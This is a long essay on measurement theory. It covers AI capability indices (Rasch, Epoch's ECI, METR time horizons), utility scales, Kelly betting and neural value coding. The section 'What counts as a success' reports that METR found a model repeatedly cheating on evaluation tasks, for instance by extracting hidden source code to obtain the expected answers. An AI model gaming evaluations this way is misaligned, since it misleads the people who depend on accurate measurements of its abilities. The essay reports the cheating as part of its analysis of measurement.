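probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. The probability rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88 per cent when it is two units above.

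Psychometricians often treat the Rasch model as the simplest case of item response theory, a family of models for answers to individual questions. *Psychometric Approach*, a chapter of a technical manual for children's tests, points out that the model is distinctive because it allows people and questions to be compared separately. Suppose 300 people solve question 1 but not question 2, and 100 people do the reverse. The model implies that question 2 is harder by the natural logarithm of 300/100, or about 1.1 units, whether these people are strong or weak. If strong candidates split three to one and weak candidates split evenly, the model is wrong for these questions.

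Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so the zero is arbitrary but the differences are meaningful. The spacing is also partly conventional. If we replace ability θ and difficulty *b* with *A* = e^θ and *B* = e^*b*, the odds of success are *A*/*B*, and someone with twice the *A* has twice the odds on every question. Both versions fit the answers equally well, just as joining rods end to end can be represented by either addition or multiplication.

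Rasch's model also doesn't account for what the answers are worth. Suppose the situations in the four-situation example are test questions of difficulty 0. Policy P gets three right, so its estimated ability is 1.1. Policy Q gets one right, so its estimated ability is −1.1, even though its expected utility is far higher. Changing the difficulties wouldn't put Q ahead, because for candidates who answer the same questions, the estimate depends only on how many they get right.

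### Does psychometrics test for quantity?

Michell holds that an attribute can be measured only if it has the right internal structure. In 2000 he went further and called psychometrics a pathological science. He argued that psychometricians assume mental attributes are quantitative without testing the assumption, and that they hide this from themselves by adopting Stevens's broad definition of measurement.

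Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that the charge applies to the older practice of adding up test scores but not to item response models. A Rasch model is a specific hypothesis that data can refute. It also closely resembles conjoint measurement, with people and questions in place of money and delay, except that it predicts probabilities instead of a strict order. They conceded that a poor fit doesn't show which of the model's assumptions is wrong, but said the same is true of hypotheses throughout science. Test developers do check the fit. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, publishes Rasch diagnostics for its aviation English test because they indicate whether candidates and questions can share a scale, and it reports that the fit is within acceptable bounds.

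Michell answered that the distances in such a model come from the assumed shape of the errors. If people always solved every question below their ability and none above it, their answers would put people and questions in order but would contain no information about how far apart they were. Reducing the noise therefore leaves less information about distance in the answers, whereas reducing a ruler's errors makes its measurements more precise.

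Borsboom and Mellenbergh seem right that these models make predictions that could prove false. But Michell's reply shows that a good fit establishes little about whether ability is a quantity. A model with a different curve could fit the same answers just as well if the abilities were spaced to suit it. This would change the distances between the abilities but not their order.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

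The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar model to AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* should be

score = σ(α*b*(*Cm* − *Db*)),

where *Cm* is the model's capability, *Db* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Rasch's formula. The slope α*b* describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. For example, a model with capability 2.5 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, but 62 per cent if the slope is 1. Allowing different slopes gives up Rasch's separation of people from questions, because the same gain in capability now changes the odds more on some benchmarks than on others.

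The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. A program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on both sets of benchmarks.

The fit doesn't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

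This is an interval scale, like Celsius, if we accept the curve. We can say that o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the original capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.16 for o1-mini and 2.65 for GPT-5, and rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the differences. But we can't say that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the percentage depends on the scale. On the original scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81, it would be 46 per cent. Dividing the index by a model's power use in watts would be meaningless for the same reason.

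In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The October issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had put Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed Fable 5.1 at 164. A model's score can shift when results for other models arrive, because Epoch fits all the data jointly. The method has also changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

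### Steady progress or exponential progress?

An interval scale is enough for comparing rates of progress, because changing its zero or unit doesn't change the ratio between two rates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used an index of this general kind to study the developer Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), capabilities on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

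A nonlinear change of scale might change the shape of a trend. Ho and colleagues found that capability, *C*, rose by about 0.55 units a year among the leading models. They also found that the length of task a model can do, measured by how long it takes a person, is roughly proportional to e^(3.69*C*). A gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies task length by about 7.6 every year, so the same models have improved at a constant rate in capability units and exponentially in task length.

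*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that no existing measure can settle whether AI progress is exponential or has hit a wall, because such claims need an interval scale of capability. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on its scale should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equality comes from the S-shaped curve, and nobody has shown it independently.

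METR also warned that the index behind the 1.9 covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have little chance of judging for themselves.

### How many numbers describe an AI model?

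A single index is useful only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, and they mostly do. In *metabench* (2025), Alex Kipnis and colleagues analysed the answers of more than 5,000 language models to six benchmarks. They kept less than 3 per cent of the 28,632 questions and found one common factor in them, whose rank correlation with the total score was 0.94. However, many of the models were variants of the same few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 people would.

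Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number captures a model's capabilities, though they call this obviously untrue. Their index still accounts for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A separate Epoch analysis from 2025, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also found a second dimension.

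Separate indices for mathematics and software show where each model is stronger or weaker. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, but it trails Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167. Anyone choosing a model to write software would do better to use the software index instead of the overall one.

For AI models, unlike for people, one likely cause of the common factor is already known. Developers who spend more on training usually get better results on almost every test, and newer models benefit from several years of improvements at once. The common factor may therefore reflect training budgets and release dates more than any single ability in the models, and it could weaken if developers began to specialise.

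### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because it has a unit that everybody knows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

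probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β is the steepness. This is Rasch's formula again, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty, except that β can differ between models. The difficulties no longer come from the scores of the models, because METR has timed people doing the tasks.

The 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and a steepness of 1, while model B has a 50 per cent horizon of 3 hours and a steepness of 2. A succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 1-hour tasks and B does so on 1.5-hour tasks, so B is ahead when only a fifth of attempts may fail, even though A has the longer 50 per cent horizon.

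The hour is a proper unit of working time, but METR's time horizon uses it to measure difficulty, which can't be added up the way hours can. Someone who solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has worked for a thousand hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or models could divide the problems between them. A task that counts as long might be debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

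The human times also depend on which humans METR hires. They are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top hundred universities. They are new to the project, though, and somebody who works on it every day might be much faster. METR gives them the same instructions as the models and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If everyone METR hired were twice as slow, all the horizons would double and comparisons between models would stay the same. But if they were slower only at cybersecurity, a model that is good at cybersecurity would move up relative to the others.

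Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a machine. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, its success rate would have been close to half on most of these tasks.

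OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar spread in its own research. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. By kind of task, the success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in messy real work. His comparison is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a forecast about jobs. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons probably differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

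### What counts as a success

METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
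|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Timing people more precisely wouldn't bring the estimates together, because they are based on different definitions of success. Breaking the rules counts as failing to do the job in the first estimate, while any route to a passing score counts as an ability in the last.

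METR had also warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A success rate for work like this can't be calculated until someone decides what counts as good.

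A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and may help it, so a score is incomplete without the harness's name. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a model has to work out what to do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness called Provider Adapter, which is not available to rival developers, and 62.7 per cent with the neutral Standard harness. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models, since they can all use that harness, while the Provider Adapter score is better for finding out what Astra can do when well equipped.

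### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier argues that AI research needs a general theory of measurement to prevent this sort of confusion. He distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome, such as the capability inferred from that score with a statistical model. The theory would specify what must be true of AI systems for a given kind of scale to be legitimate. It would draw on the mathematics of probability, the practical methods of metrology and psychometrics, and the study of axioms like those for rods.

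He also proposes a "measurement stack". Its bottom layer covers hardware properties such as voltage and energy, which engineers can already measure in standard units. The layers above cover the operating software, the model's internal weights, its behaviour on tasks and, at the top, properties such as alignment with human values. Standards would differ between layers, but the theory would have to explain how measurements in one layer relate to those in another. Perrier expects energy use and parameter counts to be on ratio scales and leaderboards to be ordinal. A capability score from item response theory might be on an interval scale.

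Test scores can fail to give even an ordinal scale. Suppose three models take three tests and rank A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A beats B on two of the tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. "Better on most tests" therefore forms a cycle, which no single number can represent. Averaging the scores would remove the cycle, but it requires deciding how much a point on one test is worth on another. Perrier recognises that capability may need several dimensions or may be only partially ordered. His paper sets out a research programme, but doesn't test whether any particular capability satisfies the axioms.

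Large differences in intelligence can be obvious even without a scale. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no. But it points out that humans still far outperform chimpanzees, and argues that AI could one day outperform humans in a similar way. Young chimpanzees have beaten untrained people at remembering where numerals briefly appeared on a screen, but almost any weighting of tasks that includes language, planning and engineering puts humans far ahead. The comparison shows that such a gap between two kinds of mind is possible, but it doesn't show that AI will open one, or define what it would mean for a future gap to be twice as large.

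## Why utility has no natural unit

In the four-situation example, handling the emergency correctly is assigned 100 points and handling a routine request is assigned 1. For a real person, such numbers have to be found. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem shows that they can be found from the person's choices between gambles, provided the choices are consistent in certain ways. The resulting utilities are on an interval scale, so they have no natural zero or unit.

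### Reading utilities off choices

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

1. Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
2. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity).
3. If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity).
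4. If she prefers A to B, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead (independence).

One can then give every outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Anna has a knee injury that will leave her with a limp. An operation would lead either to a full recovery or to the loss of her leg, and she would be indifferent about having it if the chance of recovery were 80 per cent. If we set the utility of losing the leg at 0 and that of recovery at 1, the operation has an expected utility of 0.8 at those odds. The limp is as good to her as the operation, so its utility is also 0.8.

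| Outcome | One set of utilities | An equally valid set |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 1 | 30 |
| Limp | 0.8 | 20 |
| Loss of the leg | 0 | −20 |

Multiplying the numbers on the left by 50 and subtracting 20 gives the numbers on the right. With these, Anna is still indifferent at 80 per cent, since 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−20) = 20, and every other gamble ranks the same under both sets. An operation with a 70 per cent chance of recovery, a 20 per cent chance of a limp and a 10 per cent chance of losing the leg has an expected utility of 0.86 on the left and 23 on the right, which is higher than the utility of the limp in both cases.

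No other kind of change to the numbers fits Anna's choices. Her answer requires the limp's utility to be 0.8 times that of recovery plus 0.2 times that of losing the leg. Squaring the numbers on the left gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which keeps the order but would make her indifferent at a 64 per cent chance of recovery. Once someone picks numbers for the two extremes, which sets the zero and the unit, her choices determine everything in between.

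A utility scale can therefore show that the step from losing the leg to a limp is four times the step from a limp to recovery. Its zero point is arbitrary, so it can't show that the limp is 80 per cent as good as recovery, or that losing the leg is bad because its number is negative. In the four-situation example, policy Q's expected utility of 25 is about 33 times policy P's 0.75, but adding 100 points to every outcome would change these to 125 and 100.75, a ratio of about 1.24.

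The essay *Pinpointing Utility* recommends always stating a utility as a ratio between two differences. In its example, a day as a whale is better than a normal day by 500 times the benefit of a tasty sandwich. This means the person is indifferent between one sandwich for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of a day as a whale. It doesn't mean that 500 sandwiches would be as good as a day as a whale, since anyone would tire of sandwiches long before that. If a 30 per cent chance of sunshine is also as good to her as one sandwich, then certain sunshine must be as good as a 1-in-150 chance of a day as a whale.

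Utilities found in this way mix how a person feels about outcomes with how she feels about risk. Somebody who minded a limp as much as Anna, but was more willing to take risks, might accept the operation at 60 per cent. Many people's choices don't fit any utilities at all. In a well-known test of independence devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The only difference between the two problems is that in the first, both options include an extra 89 per cent chance of £1 million, so independence requires the same preference in each.

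### What temperature has that utility lacks

*Terminology suggestion*, a short 2013 post, proposes saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils", because "utils" sounds like an amount that one can add or double. The comparison with degrees Celsius is apt, but physicists later found an absolute zero for temperature and linked temperature to energy.

In the 1840s the standard thermometers contained air. Different gases gave almost the same readings, but the scale still depended on a particular substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, removed this dependence in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848). Sadi Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine can get from a given amount of heat flowing between a hot body and a cold one depends only on their temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson proposed spacing the degrees so that a unit of heat descending by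 one degree would produce the same work anywhere on the scale.

This scale still had no absolute zero. Thomson noted that −273° on the air thermometer, where the air's volume would shrink to nothing, corresponded to no finite temperature on his scale. In modern terms, each halving of the temperature in kelvins lowers the reading on his scale by the same number of degrees, so the readings decrease without limit.

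A few years later, Thomson drew on James Joule's measurements of how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat. A perfect engine turns some of the heat it takes in into work and releases the rest. Thomson defined the ratio of the temperatures it runs between as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat released. If the engine takes in 400 joules, does 100 joules of work and releases 300 joules, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, such as 400 K and 300 K. If the colder temperature were absolute zero, the engine would release no heat. According to BIPM's *SI unit* page on the kelvin, a change of one kelvin now corresponds by definition to a change in thermal energy of 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules.

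Physicists could define an absolute temperature scale because all perfect engines working between the same two temperatures have the same ratio of heat absorbed to heat released, and because heat and work could be measured without already having that scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are connected only to choices between lotteries. One could assign zero utility to some outcome, such as carrying on as before or never having been born, but choices between lotteries couldn't show whether that zero was correct. Their theorem doesn't link utility to a physical quantity, though a process such as the firing of neurons might provide that link.

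Temperature also has a simple test for comparing two bodies, because heat flows from the hotter to the colder when they touch. No similar test shows which of two people would gain more from a cup of coffee.

### Adding one person's utility to another's

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord give the example of Alice choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob choosing between beer and vodka. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so their utility functions alone don't give meaning to the claim that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him.

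Groups often have to make decisions without a common unit of utility. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and its utility depends only on its members' utilities, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs (summarised in *zero utils why utility wants to be additive*). The theorem doesn't supply the weights, which are in effect exchange rates between one person's units and another's.

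One way to set the weights is to fix the range, giving each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between two films at the cinema, and she prefers the comedy while he prefers the western. Each film has a total utility of 1, so they tie. Then the cinema adds a horror film. Bob likes it as little as the comedy. For Alice, the drop from the western to the horror film is nine times the drop from the comedy to the western. Her utilities are now 1 for the comedy, 0.9 for the western and 0 for the horror film, while Bob's are 0, 1 and 0. The western now wins by 1.9 to 1, although neither of them has changed their mind about the first two films.

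Another convention is to fix the variance, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread around their average. It has the same flaw in this case. Adding the horror film changes the difference between the comedy and the western from 2 standard deviations for both people to 0.22 for Alice and 2.12 for Bob.

The two conventions give different results when people care about different numbers of things. Suppose a committee has 100 possible plans. Carol wants one plan and is indifferent between the other 99. David likes 50 plans equally and dislikes the other 50 equally, and Carol's plan is one he dislikes. Fixing the range makes the difference between a good plan and a bad one equal to 1 for both. Fixing the variance makes it just over 10 standard deviations for Carol and 2 for David, so Carol can outweigh five people with David's tastes.

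Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that fixing the variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". Carol has no influence on the choice between the other 99 plans, so it may be fair for her one preference to count for more. But the variance depends on how the committee counts its options. If it listed 100 trivial variants of Carol's plan separately, the gap between her best and worst options would fall from 10 standard deviations to 2. Fixing the range avoids this problem, since duplicates don't change anyone's best or worst option.

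Other conventions exist, including one in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* that fixes the gap between a person's best option and their average one. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, under any convention that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one person a dictator, irrelevant options can affect the result and people can gain by lying. For instance, Alice could restore the tie at the cinema by pretending to dislike the western as much as the horror film. The post also describes how its author and the three philosophers searched for a principled convention of this kind, and concludes that in a certain sense the search failed.

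A more basic problem is that equal say is a principle of fairness, like one person, one vote, and doesn't measure what people have at stake. Suppose a woman with a ruptured appendix and a man with a sprained ankle both want the only available ambulance. With just two options, both conventions result in a tie.

Hardly anyone believes it really is a tie. The full title of *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* (2016) ends "Epistemic not Impossible", and the theorem is consistent with that view. It shows that preferences between lotteries don't determine how one person's gain compares with another's. There may still be a fact of the matter, and other evidence, such as knowledge of what a ruptured appendix does to people, may help us find it. But this evidence supports only rough judgements, not a shared unit.

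The same problem can arise for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose she thinks it 60 per cent likely that only welfare matters and 40 per cent likely that lying is also wrong in itself. To decide whether to tell a kind lie, she needs to compare how good it is on one theory with how bad it is on the other, but each theory has its own arbitrary unit. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) addresses this problem by drawing on the three philosophers' paper. Scaling the theories to have the same variance would let her compare them, but a theory on which almost nothing matters would then have as much influence as one on which a great deal does.

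### Money as the unit

Money is a poor unit for utility because what people will pay for something depends on how much they have. A pound is the same amount for Alice and Bob, and amounts of money add up, but equal payments need not reflect equal benefits. Suppose two patients' utilities are comparable and equal to the natural logarithm of their wealth, and that a treatment would add 0.01 to either. A patient with £10,000 would pay at most about £100 for it, while one with £1 million would pay up to about £10,000. If the treatment were sold to the highest bidder, the richer patient would get it, even though both would benefit equally.

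Even one person can put two prices on the same thing. If a treatment would add 1 to the poorer patient's utility, she would pay up to about £6,300 for it, but she would want about £17,200 to give it up if she already had a right to it. Both figures follow from the same utility function, because paying makes her poorer and selling makes her richer.

Economists sometimes correct for wealth by giving more weight to a poor person's pounds. To choose the weights, they have to judge how much more a pound is worth to a poor person than to a rich one, which still requires comparing utility between people. Money works better as a unit of value for a firm that cares only about profit, or for one person making choices too small to affect how much a pound is worth to her.

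### When value comes in bits

In some circumstances, information has a value that one can state in bits. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who bets repeatedly at even odds, so a winning bet returns twice the stake. Suppose he bets on a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. If he always stakes a fraction *f* of his wealth on heads, each head multiplies his wealth by 1 + *f* and each tail by 1 − *f*. In the long run, the number of times his wealth doubles per bet is

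*G* = 0.75 log₂(1 + *f*) + 0.25 log₂(1 − *f*).

The growth rate is highest when he stakes half his wealth on each toss, which gives 0.439 − 0.25, or about 0.19 doublings per bet. This maximum is exactly one minus the coin's entropy, which is about 0.81 bits per toss. At this rate, 100 tosses with 75 heads multiply his wealth by about 480,000.

Staking everything would maximise his expected wealth, but the first tail would ruin him. After ten such bets, his expected wealth would be 58 times what he started with, but he would have a 94 per cent chance of being broke. Even staking 90 per cent of his wealth each time would lose money in the long run, though every bet is in his favour.

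Kelly's gambler has a private wire that brings him the results of evenly matched games before the betting closes. A perfect wire carries one bit per result and lets him double his money with every bet. A wire that is right 75 per cent of the time carries 0.19 bits per result and allows 0.19 doublings per bet.

This match between information and growth holds only if the gambler can reinvest his winnings, stake any fraction of his wealth, and keep betting long enough for wins and losses to approach their expected frequencies. Even if the odds are unfair, the wire adds exactly its information rate to his growth rate, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the formulas can't be interpreted as directly in terms of information.

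Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should always bet the whole dollar on the more likely result. With a wire that is right 75 per cent of the time, he gains an average of 50 cents a week, compared with a dollar for a perfect wire. He therefore makes half as much money with less than a fifth of the information.

Kelly uses the logarithm in the formula because the logarithms of successive gains and losses add up over repeated bets, not because it describes how the gambler values money. He accepts that if the game ended after a fixed number of bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued being rich compared with being broke. The gambler would then need a utility function.

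The value of a single bit depends on what someone can do with it. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a one-bit message reveals which side is up. If the recipient can place an even bet of one dollar, she wins a dollar. If she can bet a million dollars, she wins a million, and if she can't bet, she wins nothing. Kelly's model would count both wins as one doubling, but only if each stake was her entire fortune. In the four-situation example, suppose an agent has no idea which of the two actions is right in any situation. One bit that identifies the right action for a routine request raises the agent's expected utility by 0.125, while one bit that identifies it for the emergency raises expected utility by 12.5.

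Kelly also considered using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to assign a cost to every error in a message. He pointed out that these costs would generally depend on things outside the communication system, so their average could not be equated with Shannon's rate.

### Values without a common scale

The theorem's first condition is that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang has defended an objection to this called the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist and, after careful thought, finds neither better. The law firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. If the two careers had been equally good, the legal career would now be better. But many people would still find neither career better. It follows that the original careers were not equally good, even though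 neither was better. No utility function can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", which she considers a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think such options are incomparable or that "better" is vague.

One reply is that the person doesn't know which career is better. Two rods can look equally long, and still look equally long after one grows slightly, though each has a definite length throughout. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems less likely. Someone who tastes coffee and tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and judge the same when the tea is slightly more fragrant. The case is persuasive, though people can be unsure of their own tastes. A finer ruler would show which rod is longer, but it is unclear what could show which career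 is better.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, extend the doubt to everyday decisions, such as choosing a camera or a flat. Following Chang, they hold that people compare things only with respect to some "covering value". In their example, a university is choosing between two candidates for a post. Candidate A is the better researcher, with an h-index (a measure based on citations) of 62 to B's 40, but has a teaching rating of 4 out of 10 to B's 7. If no higher value covers both research and teaching, it makes no sense to say that A's lead of 22 in research does or does not outweigh B's lead of 3 in teaching.

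Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, but they argue that many puzzling findings about choice are less surprising without one. In a preference reversal, for example, people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. This could happen if people judge options by how they rank on whichever value is relevant at the time. Combining several rankings can also produce cycles, as with the three AI models and three tests. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because people with a single scale might also reverse their preferences if they applied it carelessly, or if naming a price drew their attention to the money.

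A choice alone doesn't show that a scale of value guided it, since a hiring committee that tossed a coin would also hire somebody. The usual reply to doubts about a common scale is that people do make trade-offs, as when a renter weighs a flat's rent against its location. If a hiring committee chose consistently, one could work out how many points of h-index it would give up for a point of teaching, and this would put both values on one scale for that committee. Economists who treat utility as merely a convenient description of choices need nothing more. But the same committee's choices might imply a different exchange rate next year.

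The committee could also allow a range of exchange rates. Suppose it is sure that a point of teaching is worth at least 5 points of h-index and at most 10. B's lead in teaching is then worth between 15 and 30 points, and A's lead in research is 22, so neither candidate is definitely better. Raising A's h-index from 62 to 63 doesn't change this, as in the small-improvement argument. Raising it to 75 makes A better at every rate in the range. The committee can settle the clear cases this way without a single scale, though it would still have to explain why the range stops at 10 and not at 11.

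## Whether neurons supply a unit of value

The brain activity that produces choices between lotteries might give utility a natural unit, even though the choices themselves can't. The most literal claim of this kind is in *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011), where the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher identifies the value a person places on an option with the average firing rate of certain groups of neurons. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron can't fire much more than 1,000 times a second. On Glimcher's account, values therefore range from 0 to about 1,000, and their natural unit is the spike per second.

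Such a value would be a physical quantity in the strict sense, because anyone with a suitable electrode can count spikes. It could also have a zero point, the resting rate at which neurons fire when there is nothing to choose. A worthless option might leave the firing rate at that level, and a loss might push it lower.

Glimcher calls this quantity subjective value and distinguishes it from utility. Economists usually claim only that people choose as if they were comparing utilities. Glimcher proposes that subjective values exist in the brain and cause choices, including inconsistent ones. Popular accounts that measure human utility in spikes per second omit this distinction. A firing rate can cause choices without satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

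### Monkeys and juice

The standard evidence comes from monkeys choosing between drinks. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while offering monkeys two drinks in varying amounts. In one session with water and Kool-Aid, the monkey was nearly indifferent between one drop of its preferred drink and four drops of the other. A curve fitted to all its choices put the exchange rate at 4.1 drops to one.

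With the exchange rate rounded to 4, one can express the value of every offer in drops of B.

| Offer | Usual choice | Value of the B offer | Value of the chosen drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | A | 1 | 4 |
| 1 drop of A or 3 of B | A | 3 | 4 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 6 | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 3 | 8 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared variables like these with the firing of 931 cells in seven time windows of each trial. Some cells fired according to the value of one drink on offer (third column), others according to the value of the drink the monkey chose (last column), and a third group according to which drink the monkey chose. A cell that tracks chosen value fires about as much for one drop of A as for four drops of B, which neither the taste nor the amount alone would predict. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports that such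 cells track subjective value regardless of which way the monkey moves its eyes to choose, so they are not simply preparing the movement.

Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) described the result as a common scale for comparing goods like apples and oranges. The monkey's choices alone don't establish how that scale is spaced. If one drop of A always matches four of B, and two match eight, value could rise in proportion to the amount or with its square root, because the same offers tie either way. The firing rates provide more information, since they rise roughly linearly with the amount. But using them to space the scale means choosing those cells as the standard, much as Mach thought people had to choose a thermometer fluid.

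### Range adaptation

A larger problem for a unit of spikes per second is that the same neuron's response to a given value depends on the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that the firing rate of a cell that encodes an offer's value is a linear function of that value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values available. This adaptation makes good use of the cell's limited range of firing rates.

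Suppose a cell can fire up to 20 spikes per second above its resting rate. Each drop of A adds 10 spikes per second when the monkey's offers range from 0 to 2 drops, but only 5 when they range from 0 to 4. Firing at 10 spikes per second above rest therefore means one drop in the first case and two in the second. Spikes per second are still a good unit of firing, but the amount of value each one represents changes with the range of offers.

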